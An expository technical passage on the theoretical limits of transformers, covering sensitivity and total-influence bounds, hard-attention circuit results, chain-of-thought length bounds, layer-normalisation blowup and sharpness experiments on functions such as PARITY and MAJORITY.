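Kövér and colleagues describe transformers with $\varepsilon > 0$ as "deeply inexpressive as models of computation". This is true of a fixed network on inputs of unlimited length, but a language model has a longest input, and the theorem may only matter at much greater lengths. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the value in Chiang and Cholak's experiments, the factor for one layer is about 317. The bound on a flip includes this factor twice per layer, once for the original string and once for the flipped one, so the product is about $10^{10}$ for two layers and $10^{60}$ for twelve. Real networks should magnify changes far less, because the factor is this large only for vectors whose entries are almost equal. But the proven bound is too loose to be informative for a twelve-layer model with a context of a million tokens.

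For FIRST, a head needs a score advantage of 16 to put 90% of its attention on one token among a million, and 9.1 to do so among a thousand. Fixed weights can produce either advantage, and Hahn noted that for any maximum length there is a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length. But the lemma predicts that a head with just enough advantage for its training texts will put too little attention on its target in much longer ones, as happened to the transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on short strings.

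The lemma is a poor predictor of which functions transformers learn. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn FIRST reliably at moderate lengths but fail on PARITY, and Hahn and Rofin object that the $1/n$ bound makes both look equally hard. The bound applies to one flip at a time, and a single flip can reverse the answer in both functions. The functions differ in total influence, which is 1 for FIRST and $n$ for PARITY.

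## Hard attention and the number of tokens an output can depend on

The $1/n$ bound for soft attention does not apply to hard attention. A hard-attention head does not dilute a single token's influence by averaging, so it can compute FIRST with full confidence at any input length. Proving limits on hard attention therefore requires a different argument.

An output can depend on more tokens than the heads read, because the choice of which positions to read can depend on the whole input. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, give AND as an example. One head can compute it by scoring every −1 above every +1, so that it reads a −1 whenever the string contains one. The output depends on all $n$ tokens, although the head reads only one. But fixing any single token at −1 makes the output independent of the others.

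Hahn proved that something similar holds for every hard-attention transformer. For any fraction $C$ below 1 there is a number $c$ such that, at every sufficiently large length $n$, one can fix some of the tokens so that

- at least $Cn$ tokens remain free, and
- the output depends on at most $c$ of them.

The number $c$ depends on $C$ and on the numbers of layers and heads, but not on $n$. The theorem holds for weights of any size and numbers of any precision, and the states inside the network need not be vectors.

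### Capturing the attention of every head

The proof fixes a few tokens that attract the attention of many heads. When the token at position $i$ is +1, each position that a first-layer head at $i$ might read gets a higher score with one of the two token values. We rank the positions by this higher score and list the top $k$. If we fix any one of these $k$ tokens at its higher-scoring value, the head can read only positions on the list, whatever the other tokens are. The head has another list for when the token at position $i$ is −1. With $H$ heads, once we have fixed a token in each list this way, the new vector at position $i$ depends on at most $2kH$ tokens besides its own.

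There are $Hn$ heads in the layer, and we may fix only a small share of the $n$ tokens. Hahn starts with tokens that appear on very many lists. Fixing such a token at the value that most of these lists favour captures at least half of them at once, so this step uses up few tokens. Each remaining token is then on a limited number of lists, and a random choice can deal with the rest. We fix each free token with a small probability $q$, at −1 or +1 with equal chances. A list fails if none of its $k$ tokens ends up fixed at its better value, which has probability

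$$(1 - q/2)^k .$$

For $q = 0.1$ and $k = 100$ this is 0.6%, but with a million lists we should still expect about 5,900 failures, and the theorem allows none.

The Lovász Local Lemma closes this gap. It shows that, with positive probability, none of a collection of unlikely events happens if each depends on only a few of the others. In its simplest form, it requires $e\,p\,(d+1) \le 1$, where $p$ bounds the probability of each event and $d$ the number of others it depends on. Here $p$ falls exponentially as $k$ grows, while $d$ grows only like $k^2$, so a large enough $k$ works for every input length. Hahn adds the event that the random choice fixes too many tokens, and uses a more general form of the lemma to avoid this event too.

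Every first-layer vector now depends on a bounded number of tokens, so we can treat these vectors as the inputs of a network with one layer fewer and repeat the argument. For example, to keep 90% of the tokens free in a two-layer network, we can keep about 95% of those still free at each step.

### How fast the bound grows

In later layers, each incoming vector depends on up to $c$ tokens instead of one. It can take $2^c$ values, so each head needs $2^c$ lists, and every vector on a list brings $c$ tokens with it. Removing a layer, which Hahn calls depth reduction, therefore changes the bound as follows:

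$$c \;\to\; c\,(2^c k H + 1).$$

If $c = 1$ at the start, $k = 10$, and each layer has one head, the bound is 21 after one layer and about 440 million after two. But the proof needs $k$ to exceed $2^{c+1}c$, which is about 88 million when $c = 21$, and this raises the bound after two layers to about $4 \times 10^{15}$. The theorem applies as the input length grows without limit, and it has no consequences for inputs of practical size.

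A better proof could lower these numbers, but not below $(H+1)^L$. Suppose the positional encodings direct the heads so that, in each layer, each position combines its own value with those of $H$ other positions. After $L$ layers, the last position can hold the parity of $(H+1)^L$ tokens. A hard-attention network with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer could in principle compute PARITY this way on $13^{12}$ tokens, or about 23 trillion.

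### PARITY, brackets and all-ones strings

A hard-attention network cannot compute PARITY on long enough inputs. After we fix the tokens that the theorem provides, the output depends on almost none of the free ones. Flipping a free token that the output doesn't depend on changes PARITY but not the output, so the network is wrong on exactly half of the strings that contain the fixed tokens. Unlike the results for soft attention, this rules out perfect accuracy without any condition on the margin.

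A hard-attention model cannot compute MAJORITY for a similar reason. With $C = 0.9$, assigning any values to the $c$ tokens that still matter makes the output constant, but more than half of the tokens are still free and can decide the majority either way.

Hahn's proof for bracket strings needs only one type of bracket. Hahn makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets, then fixes at most another tenth of the tokens to control which tokens the heads attend to. The remaining brackets can still make the string correctly nested or not, but the output depends on only a bounded number of them, so the network cannot recognise Dyck strings. The argument requires unlimited nesting depth. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) report in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that Yao and colleagues showed in 2021 that hard attention can recognise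 bracket strings whose nesting never exceeds a fixed depth.

Hahn's method does not exclude the language of all-ones strings, which is AND in another form, because a single −1 forces the answer "no". It does not exclude palindromes either, because fixing one mismatched pair also forces the answer "no". In Hao and colleagues' two-layer construction for palindromes, each position compares its token with the one at the mirror position, and the last position then checks for a mismatch. In general, Hahn's method excludes a function if, for some fraction, fixing that fraction of the tokens can never force the output, whichever tokens are fixed and whatever their values.

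KKL provides much smaller coalitions for balanced functions, but their values are chosen after the other tokens are known and may still fail to force the output. In Hahn's theorem, the fixed values don't depend on the other tokens, and setting the last $c$ tokens as well determines the output.

### Total influence of constant-depth circuits

Hahn's proof shows that a network fails on strings containing certain fixed tokens, but these strings are a tiny share of all strings. A bound on total influence also covers the average string, and the theory of Boolean circuits provides such a bound. The class AC⁰ contains the functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with a constant number of levels and a number of wires that grows at most polynomially in $n$. The AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. Hao and colleagues proved that every function a hard-attention transformer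 can compute is in AC⁰.

Their proof shows that order $\log n$ bits can describe each state in the network. An initial state consists of a token, its position and the input length. Each layer adds the states that the $H$ heads select, which multiplies the number of bits by $H+1$. Only the ranking of the attention scores matters, so ranks can replace the scores, and these also take order $\log n$ bits. This many bits have only polynomially many possible values, so a polynomial-size circuit with three levels can compute any function of them. Comparing every pair of scores identifies the state that each head selects, and a few more gates copy it. Each layer of the transformer becomes 11 levels of gates.

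Linial, Mansour and Nisan bounded the total influence of such circuits, and Boppana sharpened the result. As *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015) states it, a function computed by a circuit of depth $d$ and size $S$ has

$$I(f) \le \big(O(\log S)\big)^{d-1}.$$

Randomly fixing tokens also explains this bound. If each token stays free with probability $p$ and is otherwise fixed at random, the free tokens are on average pivotal as often as before, so the remaining function has expected total influence $p\,I(f)$. When $p$ is of order $1/(\log S)^{d-1}$, Håstad's switching lemma shows that the circuit usually reduces to a decision tree that reads only a few tokens. Only tokens the tree reads can be pivotal, so $p\,I(f)$ is at most a constant.

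For a hard-attention transformer, $d$ is constant and $\log S$ is of order $\log n$, so the total influence is at most a fixed power of $\log n$. PARITY has total influence $n$ and MAJORITY about $0.8\sqrt n$, which excludes both. For PARITY we can also bound the accuracy. The average of $f \cdot \mathrm{PARITY}$ is the Fourier coefficient of $f$ on the full set, and $n$ times its square is at most $I(f)$. The share of random strings on which $f$ agrees with PARITY is therefore at most

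$$\frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{I(f)}{n}},$$

which tends to one half.

This bound is also too large to be useful at practical lengths. For 1,000 binary tokens and two layers with one head each, Hao and colleagues' construction needs about 25 levels of gates and tables with $2^{88}$ rows. Even without the hidden constant, the bound on total influence is then above $10^{40}$, although the total influence of a function of 1,000 bits cannot exceed 1,000. The converse of the theorem is also false, because some functions with low total influence have no small constant-depth circuit that approximates them.

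### Soft attention and threshold circuits

The circuit argument fails when a head can average, because an average over many positions can take exponentially many values, and order $\log n$ bits are then too few to describe a state. Hao and colleagues point out that this happens even with averaging hard attention, which takes the mean over all positions tied for the highest score. When all positions have equal scores, the head computes MEAN, and applying a threshold to the result gives MAJORITY.

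*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) places these averaging transformers, with floating-point numbers, in the larger class TC⁰, whose circuits may also use majority gates. Softmax transformers of limited precision are in TC⁰ too. But TC⁰ contains PARITY as well as MAJORITY. A majority gate with added constant inputs can test whether at least $k$ tokens are −1, and the number of −1s is odd exactly when, for some odd $k$, it is at least $k$ but not at least $k+1$. So membership in TC⁰ does not limit total influence to less than its maximum, $n$.

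Soft attention can compute PARITY if the network grows with the input. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that one attention-only layer needs exactly $k$ heads to compute the parity of $k$ bits.

Many recent open-weight models combine hard selection with soft averaging. In DeepSeek's sparse attention, a scoring step picks about 2,048 earlier tokens, and ordinary attention averages over those. Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, studies a general version in which each of $L$ layers selects $k$ tokens. Such a model can compute PARITY and MAJORITY once $k^L$ exceeds $n$, because the layers can combine tokens in a tree. Ding therefore uses a harder task, in which the parities of several blocks of bits form an address and the output is the bit at that address in an $N$-bit table. Two layers of full attention can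 solve this task exactly. Sparse attention with a constant number of layers and small hidden states is barely more accurate than guessing on random inputs if $k$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/(L-1)}$.

The theorem gives little support for Ding's suggestion that this limitation may help explain why open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Ding shows that sparse attention solves the task if and only if $k^{L-1} \ge N$. Language models have dozens of layers, and with $k = 2048$, three are enough for a table of four million bits.

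### Reasoning steps

A model that writes intermediate tokens and reads them back can overcome these limits. The obvious method for PARITY is to write the parity of the first token, then of the first two, and so on, which takes $n$ steps. Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer needs a chain of reasoning tokens of length at least proportional to $n$ to compute PARITY. This holds even if each input length has its own network and the vocabulary of reasoning tokens grows, as long as the numbers of layers and heads stay bounded.

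The proof extends Hahn's. It first fixes a small share of the input so that every vector computed at an input position, in every layer, depends on at most $c$ tokens. To write one reasoning token, the model uses $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers. Fixing at most $c$ more input tokens controls what one of these heads reads, so fixing at most $cHL$ tokens determines the reasoning token. A chain of $M$ steps therefore requires fixing at most $cHLM$ tokens. If $M$ grows more slowly than $n$, the model's answer is determined while most of the input is still unfixed, whereas PARITY is not determined until every token is fixed.

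The constant is again tiny. With two layers, one head and $c$ = 440 million, the proof rules out only chains with fewer than about one step per 880 million input tokens. In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, ordinary soft-attention transformers could skip about two of every three steps in the chain before accuracy fell.

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, help far less than intermediate results. Amiri and colleagues show that a hard-attention model that writes only dots before its answer needs a number of dots that grows faster than any power of $n$ to compute PARITY. The dots carry no information, so they only lengthen the input to a single pass, and that pass remains within AC⁰.

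Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) prove in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* that the minimum number of chain-of-thought steps a one-layer model with one hard-attention head needs to compute a function equals the function's rank. Rank is an older measure of the complexity of decision trees. AND has rank 1, and PARITY on $n$ bits has rank $n$. Finding the position of the $k$-th 1 in a string takes exactly $k$ steps, and extra heads don't reduce this number if the string is long enough.

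Amiri and colleagues' bounds apply to the worst-case input. Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, prove an average-case bound for multiplying two random $N$-bit numbers. The number of scratch tokens required again grows in proportion to $N$, and with too few, the probability of writing the correct product is exponentially small. For example, a model with one layer, one head, and at most 10 scratch tokens succeeds with probability below one in a million at $N = 40{,}960$.

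Baliga and Kim also found an error in a lemma about average sensitivity in the earlier paper. Assuming a conjecture that Baliga and Kim have since proved, the lemma stated that every function that predicts the middle digit of a product from the two numbers and the correct earlier digits has average sensitivity of order $N$. But the earlier digits are correct in only one of every $2^{N-1}$ possible strings. A function can predict the digit perfectly on those strings and be constant on all others, and for $N = 20$ its total influence is at most 0.0002. The bounds on reasoning steps for PARITY and for a single middle digit have separate proofs and remain valid.

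Similar limits apply to soft attention if its numerical precision is low enough. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, rounds every stored number to a fixed number of bits. To compute the parity of a string and combine it with one requested bit, attention-only models of fixed depth and logarithmic width then need a scratchpad that grows at least as fast as some power of the input length. Adding a recurrent layer, which can update the parity at each token, removes the need for a scratchpad.

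PARITY is easy, however, in another model of limited attention. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of the input to the later part. Under this limit, PARITY needs no intermediate steps because one bit summarises everything read so far, while MAJORITY needs a number of steps proportional to $n$.

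## How layer normalisation raises the limit on total influence

Layer normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$ escapes the $1/n$ bound because it divides by a standard deviation that can itself be of order $1/n$. Two numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose $n$ is odd, an attention head has computed the average $m$ of the tokens, and the network passes the vector $(m, -m)$ to layer normalisation. The two entries have mean 0 and standard deviation $|m|$, so the result is

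$$\left(\frac{m}{|m|},\, -\frac{m}{|m|}\right) = \pm(1, -1),$$

and its first entry is MAJORITY. In a string with one more +1 than −1, $m$ equals $1/n$, and flipping a +1 changes it to $-1/n$. The difference is $2/n$ before normalisation and 2 afterwards, however long the string. At $n = 101$ this one step raises the total influence from 0.0099, the value for MEAN, to 8.04. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ the first entry at such a string would be 0.95 for $n = 101$ but only 0.03 for $n = 10{,}001$, so the $1/n$ decay returns.

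### PARITY with full confidence

Chiang and Cholak use the same step to repair their PARITY network, whose output $s$ always has the right sign but shrinks as $1/n^2$. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean and rescales the vectors in every layer, and either operation could spoil the construction. They keep the mean at zero by storing each number together with its negative, which doubles the width from 9 to 18. The rescaling doesn't change the sign of $s$. The MLPs have no bias terms, so multiplying their input by a positive number multiplies their output by the same number, and in the attention scores the rescaling only changes the size of a positive constant.

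An extra layer then cancels every entry except two, leaving $(s, -s, 0, \dots, 0)$. The standard deviation of this vector is $|s|\sqrt{2/d}$. Dividing by it turns $s$ into $\pm\sqrt{d/2}$, which is $\pm 3$ for $d = 18$, and removes the factor $1/n^2$. Multiplying by a constant can then give any desired confidence. For example, an output of $\pm 4.6$ gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 at every length.

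The extra layer works for any transformer whose output has the right sign on every string. So with $\varepsilon = 0$, a network that is always right can be made right with a margin, which is impossible in general under the $1/n$ bound. Chiang and Cholak tested their network on 1,000 random strings at each length. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the cross-entropy did not depend on the length. With a positive $\varepsilon$, it was lower than without layer normalisation but still rose towards one bit as the strings got longer.

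### Measuring the magnification

The cost of this trick is a very large normalisation factor. In the last layer of the PARITY network, the factor is $\sqrt{d/2}/|s|$, which grows as $n^2$. Hahn and Rofin asked how large such factors must be in any transformer that computes a sensitive function. At position $w$ in layer $k$, normalisation multiplies by

$$N_w^{(k)}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(Y_w^{(k)}) + \varepsilon}} .$$

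The layer-norm blowup takes the largest factor in each layer and multiplies over the layers:

$$B(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} \max_w \left(1 + N_w^{(k)}(x)\right).$$

The added 1 is a technical convenience and matters little when the factors are large.

A flip compares two strings, and each string has its own normalisation factors. Take two vectors $Y$ and $Y'$ with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$. Then

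$$\frac{Y}{\sigma} - \frac{Y'}{\sigma'} = \frac{Y - Y'}{\sigma'} + \frac{Y(\sigma' - \sigma)}{\sigma\sigma'} .$$

The standard deviations differ by no more than the length of $Y - Y'$. If $Y$ has bounded length, normalisation therefore magnifies the difference by at most a constant times $(1 + 1/\sigma)(1 + 1/\sigma')$. Multiplying these last two factors over all the layers gives $B(x)\,B(x^{\oplus i})$, which is why the results below involve the square of the blowup.

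### Why first-layer scores drop out for most inputs

The earlier $1/n$ bound contained an exponential in the size of the attention scores for every layer. Hahn and Rofin remove the first layer's exponential for all but a few inputs.

Before the first layer, the vector at position $j$ is the sum of a token embedding and a positional encoding. For a head at a given position, the score of position $j$ is therefore the sum of a term that depends on $j$ and a term that depends on the token $x_j$. Exponentiation turns this sum into a product, so the attention weight is proportional to $\gamma_j$ for one token value and $\gamma_j(1+\rho)$ for the other, say +1. The factor $1+\rho$ may be very large, but it is the same at every position.

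Now rank the positions by $\gamma_j$ and draw a random string. Once $q$ is larger than a multiple of $\log n$, it is almost certain that at least a quarter of the positions ranked above $q$ contain a +1. Each of these has at least as much weight as position $q$ could ever have, so position $q$ gets at most about $4/q$ of the attention. Adding $4/q$ over all positions gives about $4\ln n$, and the few top-ranked positions contribute at most 1 each. Working this out for all single flips together, Hahn and Rofin obtain

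$$\sum_{q=1}^n \sum_{j=1}^n \big|\hat a_{ij}(x) - \hat a_{ij}(x^{\oplus q})\big| \le 136\ln n + 10$$

for every position $i$ and every first-layer head, on all but a fraction $H/n^2$ of strings. The size of the key and query matrices does not appear. Since attention weights add up to 1, the left side can never exceed $2n$, so with these constants the inequality only says something for inputs of more than about 415 tokens.

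The exceptional strings are unavoidable, because for the log-scaled head that picks out a single 1 among zeros, the sum is at least $n - 2$ at the all-zeros string. In a random string, about $n/2$ ones share the attention, so no single flip has much effect. A head that finds the first token doesn't produce a large sum either, because only one of the $n$ flips has a large effect.

The argument fails in later layers because the vectors at different positions may all depend on the same tokens, so their scores no longer behave like independent random quantities. Hahn and Rofin use the worst-case bound for these layers. Their PARITY network, which has scores of order $n^2$, shows that the bound must still depend in some way on the later key and query matrices.

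### The bound at one input and on average

Combining these steps gives Hahn and Rofin's Theorem 4. For a transformer $T$ with any $\varepsilon \ge 0$, all but a fraction $H/n^2$ of strings satisfy

$$\frac{s(T,x)}{C\sqrt{n\log n}} \le B(x)^2 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n B(x^{\oplus i})^2 .$$

The square root of $n$ comes from uncertainty about the blowups of the neighbouring strings. Let $u_i$ be the effect of flip $i$ on the first layer, before normalisation. The $u_i$ add up to order $\log n$ on most strings, and the effect of flip $i$ on the output is at most a constant times $B(x)\,B(x^{\oplus i})\,u_i$. If $x$ and all its neighbours had the same blowup $B$, the sensitivity would be at most of order $B^2\log n$. But the blowup may be largest at the neighbours where $u_i$ is large. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality covers this case, but replaces $\log n$ in the bound with $\sqrt{n\log n}$.

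Corollary 5 averages over all strings. Flipping token $i$ merely rearranges the strings, so the neighbours' blowups have the same average as the blowup itself. The result is

$$C\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[B(x)^2\big] \ge \frac{I(T)}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac Hn ,$$

where the last term allows for the exceptional strings. (Adding two equal averages would give a factor of 2, but the proof of Theorem 4 has a factor of 1/2 to spare.)

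The constant $C$ is the product of

$$\exp\Big(4d\sum_{k=2}^{L}\max_h \big\|K_{k,h}^\top Q_{k,h}\big\|\Big)$$

and a polynomial in $H$, $d$, the norms of the other weight matrices, and the length of the longest token embedding or positional encoding. It does not depend on $n$ if the weights and encodings stay bounded. The sum starts at the second layer, so the first layer's attention can become sharper with length at no cost.

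Total influence here is measured on the network's numerical output. The output of Chiang and Cholak's network without layer normalisation has the right sign on every string, but for even $n$ its total influence is at most $4/n^3$, so the corollary does not constrain the network. If a network computes a two-valued function $f$ with margin $\xi$, each pivotal flip changes the output by at least $2\xi$, so $I(T)$ is at least $\xi^2 I(f)$.

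### What the bound predicts for the four functions

The table gives the right side of the corollary for exact outputs, without the small term $H/n$. The last column comes from a different bound, explained below.

| Function | Lower bound on $C\,\mathbb{E}[B^2]$ | At $n = 10{,}001$ | Required growth of $\mathbb{E}[B^2]$ if first-layer scores are bounded too |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ | 33 | $n$ |
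| MAJORITY | about $0.8/\sqrt{\log n}$ | 0.26 | $\sqrt n$ |
| FIRST | $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ | 0.0033 | $n$ |
| MEAN | $1/(n\sqrt{n\log n})$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | none |

Only PARITY requires a growing blowup on average. Its total influence is $n$, and dividing by $\sqrt{n\log n}$ gives $\sqrt{n/\log n}$. The latest version of Hahn and Rofin's paper has $\sqrt n/\log n$, which is true but slightly weaker than their corollary implies.

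For MAJORITY, some strings require a larger blowup than the average indicates. When the tokens split as evenly as possible, $(n+1)/2$ of them are pivotal, and Theorem 4 requires a squared blowup of order $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, either at the string or on average over its neighbours. The blowup must therefore grow at least as fast as $(n/\log n)^{1/4}$, although Hahn and Rofin write $n^{1/4}$. Such strings make up about $1.6/\sqrt n$ of the total, far more than the fraction $H/n^2$ that the theorem may exclude, so the theorem applies to nearly all of them.

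FIRST needs no growth in blowup because a first-layer head can single out the first token with scores that grow as $\log n$, and these scores do not enter $C$. If the scores must stay bounded, the blowup has to grow. Kövér and colleagues restate the worst-case version of the bound, in which a flip moves the output by at most a constant times $B(x)\,B(x^{\oplus i})/n$. This constant, unlike $C$, depends on the first layer's key and query matrices. To compute FIRST with a fixed margin, a network must move its output by a fixed amount whenever token 1 flips, so $B(x)\,B(x^{\oplus 1})$ must be at least of order $n$ for every string. The average squared blowup must then also be at least of order $n$. The same reasoning gives order $n$ for PARITY, and for MAJORITY order $n$ near balance and hence order $\sqrt n$ on average.

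When all the weights are bounded, Corollary 5 does not give the best available bound, even for PARITY. It is still useful because it separates PARITY from FIRST, which the worst-case bound treats alike. It can do this only if first-layer attention is allowed to sharpen as the input gets longer.

Hahn and Rofin prove their results only for encoders that return a single number. The results are also asymptotic, and the constant can be so large that they restrict a network only on extremely long inputs. If a network has two layers of width 128, and $\|K^\top Q\|$ is 1 in the second layer, the exponential factor alone is $e^{512}$, or about $10^{222}$. Since $B$ is never below 1, the corollary would restrict such a network for PARITY only on inputs of more than $10^{440}$ tokens.

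### PARITY without layer normalisation

High total influence can also arise without layer normalisation, but it requires more than one layer of attention. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation has total influence of at most $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$, even if an answer counts as correct whenever it gets the highest score, however small the margin.

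With the last token fixed, each head's output at the last position is a ratio of two linear functions of the other tokens, because every term in the softmax sums depends on only one token. The MLP and the final comparison then reduce to a fixed number of polynomial inequalities whose degree does not depend on $n$. A theorem of Kane bounds the total influence of each polynomial's sign by $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$, and the answer can change only if one of these signs changes. The argument extends to layer normalisation because polynomial equations can also describe a square root. A single layer therefore cannot compute PARITY, however much magnification layer normalisation provides. The result also holds for left-to-right models, because their last position also attends to every token.

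With one layer, MAJORITY reaches total influence of order $\sqrt n$. Hahn and Rofin point out that two nested majorities are enough for PARITY. The number of 1s in a string is odd exactly when more than half of the 1s meet this condition: more than half of all the 1s have appeared by that point, counting the current one. With three 1s, the second and third meet it, which is two of the three. With four, only the third and fourth meet it, which is exactly half and so not a majority. Each majority contributes a factor of order $\sqrt n$, and the two factors multiply to $n$.

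Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network needs the positional encoding $i/n$, which depends on the length of the whole input. A model that reads from left to right doesn't have this length in advance. Kozachinskiy and colleagues therefore construct a four-layer soft-attention network for PARITY whose encodings depend only on the position. It has no layer normalisation, works with or without masking later positions, and gives a confident answer on long inputs.

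Let $k$ be the number of 1s. The first layer divides the input into several interleaved parts, so that 1s make up only a small share of each, and the remaining layers process the parts in parallel. For each part, a head computes a number $\gamma$ between 5 and 10 that encodes $k$. The next layer averages $i^{10}$ over the positions $i$ with weights proportional to $i^{\gamma}$, which turns small differences in $\gamma$ into very large ones. In the last layer, the attention score is highest at position $i = k$, exceeding the scores at all other positions by order $n^6$, and the head uses the positional encoding to determine whether $k$ is even or odd. The final MLP combines the results from the parts.

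The encodings must contain entries of about $i^{10}$, which reach $10^{30}$ at position 1,000. In Hahn and Rofin's terms, $C$ now grows instead of the blowup, because $C$ includes the size of the positional encodings.

### The trade-off in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin also tested whether trained networks trade large weights against a large blowup. Taking logarithms in the corollary gives, for large $n$, approximately

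$$\tfrac12\log C + \log\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[B^2]} \ge \tfrac12\log\frac{I(T)}{\sqrt{n\log n}} .$$

Since $C$ is exponential in the size of some weights, they expected the parameter norm to trade off against the logarithm of the blowup. For PARITY, the sum of the two should also rise with input length.

They trained encoders with two layers, two heads and width 128 on random strings, each on one function at one length. To get networks with different weights, they varied the learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.0005 and the weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training) between 0 and 0.4. They discarded every run whose mean squared error stayed above 0.001. For each remaining run, they computed the norm of all parameters except the positional encodings, and the product of the largest normalisation factors.

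For all four functions, networks with smaller weights had a larger blowup. PARITY networks trained on longer strings also needed more blowup at the same parameter norm, or larger weights at the same blowup, but Hahn and Rofin saw little or no dependence on length for MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN. When they compared the functions directly at lengths 5, 10, 15 and 20, PARITY looked like the others at length 5 but needed larger weights for the same blowup at the longer lengths.

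These results agree with the predicted direction, but they hardly test the rate. Between lengths 5 and 20, $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ rises only from 1.8 to 2.6, which adds 0.19 to the right side of the inequality. The parameter norm is also a rough substitute for $C$, because it includes the first layer's key and query matrices and leaves out the positional encodings. At these lengths the proven bound is far from restricting anything, so the measured trade-off must have a more direct cause than the inequality.

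The same trade-off appears within single training runs. As networks learned PARITY, the blowup rose slightly but suddenly when the loss fell. Weight decay then gradually reduced the parameter norm, and the blowup grew exponentially while the networks kept computing the same function.

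## Why sensitive functions are fragile and rare among transformer weights

Normalisation scales a vector up by a large factor only when its entries are almost equal, and a slight change in the weights can make them less equal. In Chiang and Cholak's PARITY network, the last normalisation receives the vector $(s, -s, 0, \dots, 0)$ with 18 entries and turns $s$ into $\pm 3$. Suppose $s = \pm 0.0002$, which is slightly larger in magnitude than the version without normalisation reaches at length 100. If a bias adds 0.01 to the third entry, the first entry after normalisation becomes −0.16 for one parity and −0.33 for the other, instead of 3 and −3. Both values are negative, so the network now gives every string the same answer.

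Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility is unavoidable for wide enough transformers whose total influence grows in proportion to the input length. They measure it by sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights $\theta$ move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

$$\mathrm{Sh}_{\rho,n}(T) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2 .$$

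The positional encodings stay fixed. For a transformer with $L$ layers, width $d > 12L$ and outputs between −1 and +1, their Theorem 6 states that

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\,\liminf_{n \to \infty}\,\mathrm{Sh}_{\rho,n}(T) \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{I(T)}{2n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)} ,$$

where $\Omega(d)$ grows at least in proportion to $d$. If the outputs are exactly −1 and +1, the theorem has $n$ in place of $2n$.

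For PARITY, the right side is close to 1 in a wide network. A network that outputs 0 on every string also has a mean squared error of 1 on PARITY, so after a tiny random change, the wide network is on average no better on long strings than one that always outputs 0. For MAJORITY and FIRST, $I(f)/n$ tends to zero, so the theorem gives no bound.

At any fixed input length, a small enough change in the weights leaves the outputs almost unchanged. The theorem instead fixes the size of the change and lets the length grow. It implies that the change a PARITY network can tolerate shrinks to zero as inputs get longer. Hahn and Rofin use this to explain why transformers that learn PARITY on short strings fail on longer ones. Even if some setting of the weights computes PARITY perfectly at every length, training would have to find it exactly.

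The theorem is nontrivial only when $\varepsilon = 0$. If $\varepsilon$ is positive and the weights are bounded, $I(T)/n$ tends to zero for every transformer, and the right side is never positive.

### Why a small change removes high sensitivity

The proof uses the biases that the network adds just before each normalisation. A random change in the weights adds the same random vector to every position in a layer. For the normalisation factor at some position to exceed about $n^{3/d}$, this vector must almost cancel the variation among the position's own entries. This requires it to land in a ball of radius about $n^{-3/d}$ in a space of roughly $d$ dimensions, which has a probability of order $n^{-3}$. There are $n$ positions and $n+1$ strings (a string $x$ and its neighbours), so the chance of such a factor anywhere in the layer is of order $1/n$. The term $L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$ in the theorem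 accounts for the chance that the random change barely moves one of these biases.

With all the factors this small, the blowup is at most of order $n^{3L/d}$. The bound on sensitivity in terms of the squared blowup then limits the changed network's sensitivity to order

$$n^{1/2 + 6L/d}\sqrt{\log n} ,$$

which grows more slowly than $n$ exactly when $d > 12L$. Hahn and Rofin give LLaMA-7B as an example of a typical shape, with $d = 4096$ and $L = 32$. The exponent is then 0.55.

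We still have to show that a network $T$ whose total influence is proportional to $n$ cannot be close to a network $T'$ whose total influence grows more slowly. For a small number $\delta$, we compare the Fourier weight the two networks have on sets of more than $\delta n$ tokens. In $T$, the smaller sets contribute at most $\delta n$ to the total influence, and the larger ones at most $n$ times their weight, so the larger sets have weight at least $I(T)/n - \delta$. In $T'$ they have weight at most $I(T')/(\delta n)$, which tends to zero. The mean squared difference between the two networks is therefore at least about $I(T)/n - \delta$, where $\delta$ can be as small as we like. This bound is twice the one stated for outputs that are not two-valued, because Hahn and Rofin use a higher cut-off than $\delta n$.

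The argument assumes that positional encodings stay bounded, so it does not cover the four-layer PARITY network of Kozachinskiy and colleagues. That network magnifies tiny differences between numbers, so it may be fragile too.

### Sharpness in trained networks

To test the prediction, Hahn and Rofin trained encoders on each of the four example functions, at lengths from 4 to 30 and with ten random initialisations per length. The encoders were the same size as those in their trade-off experiments. They then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 to every weight and measured how much the outputs changed. The table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to sharpness against length.

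| Function | Increase in sharpness per additional token |
|---|---|
| PARITY | 0.050 |
| MAJORITY | 0.0018 |
| FIRST | 0.00006 |
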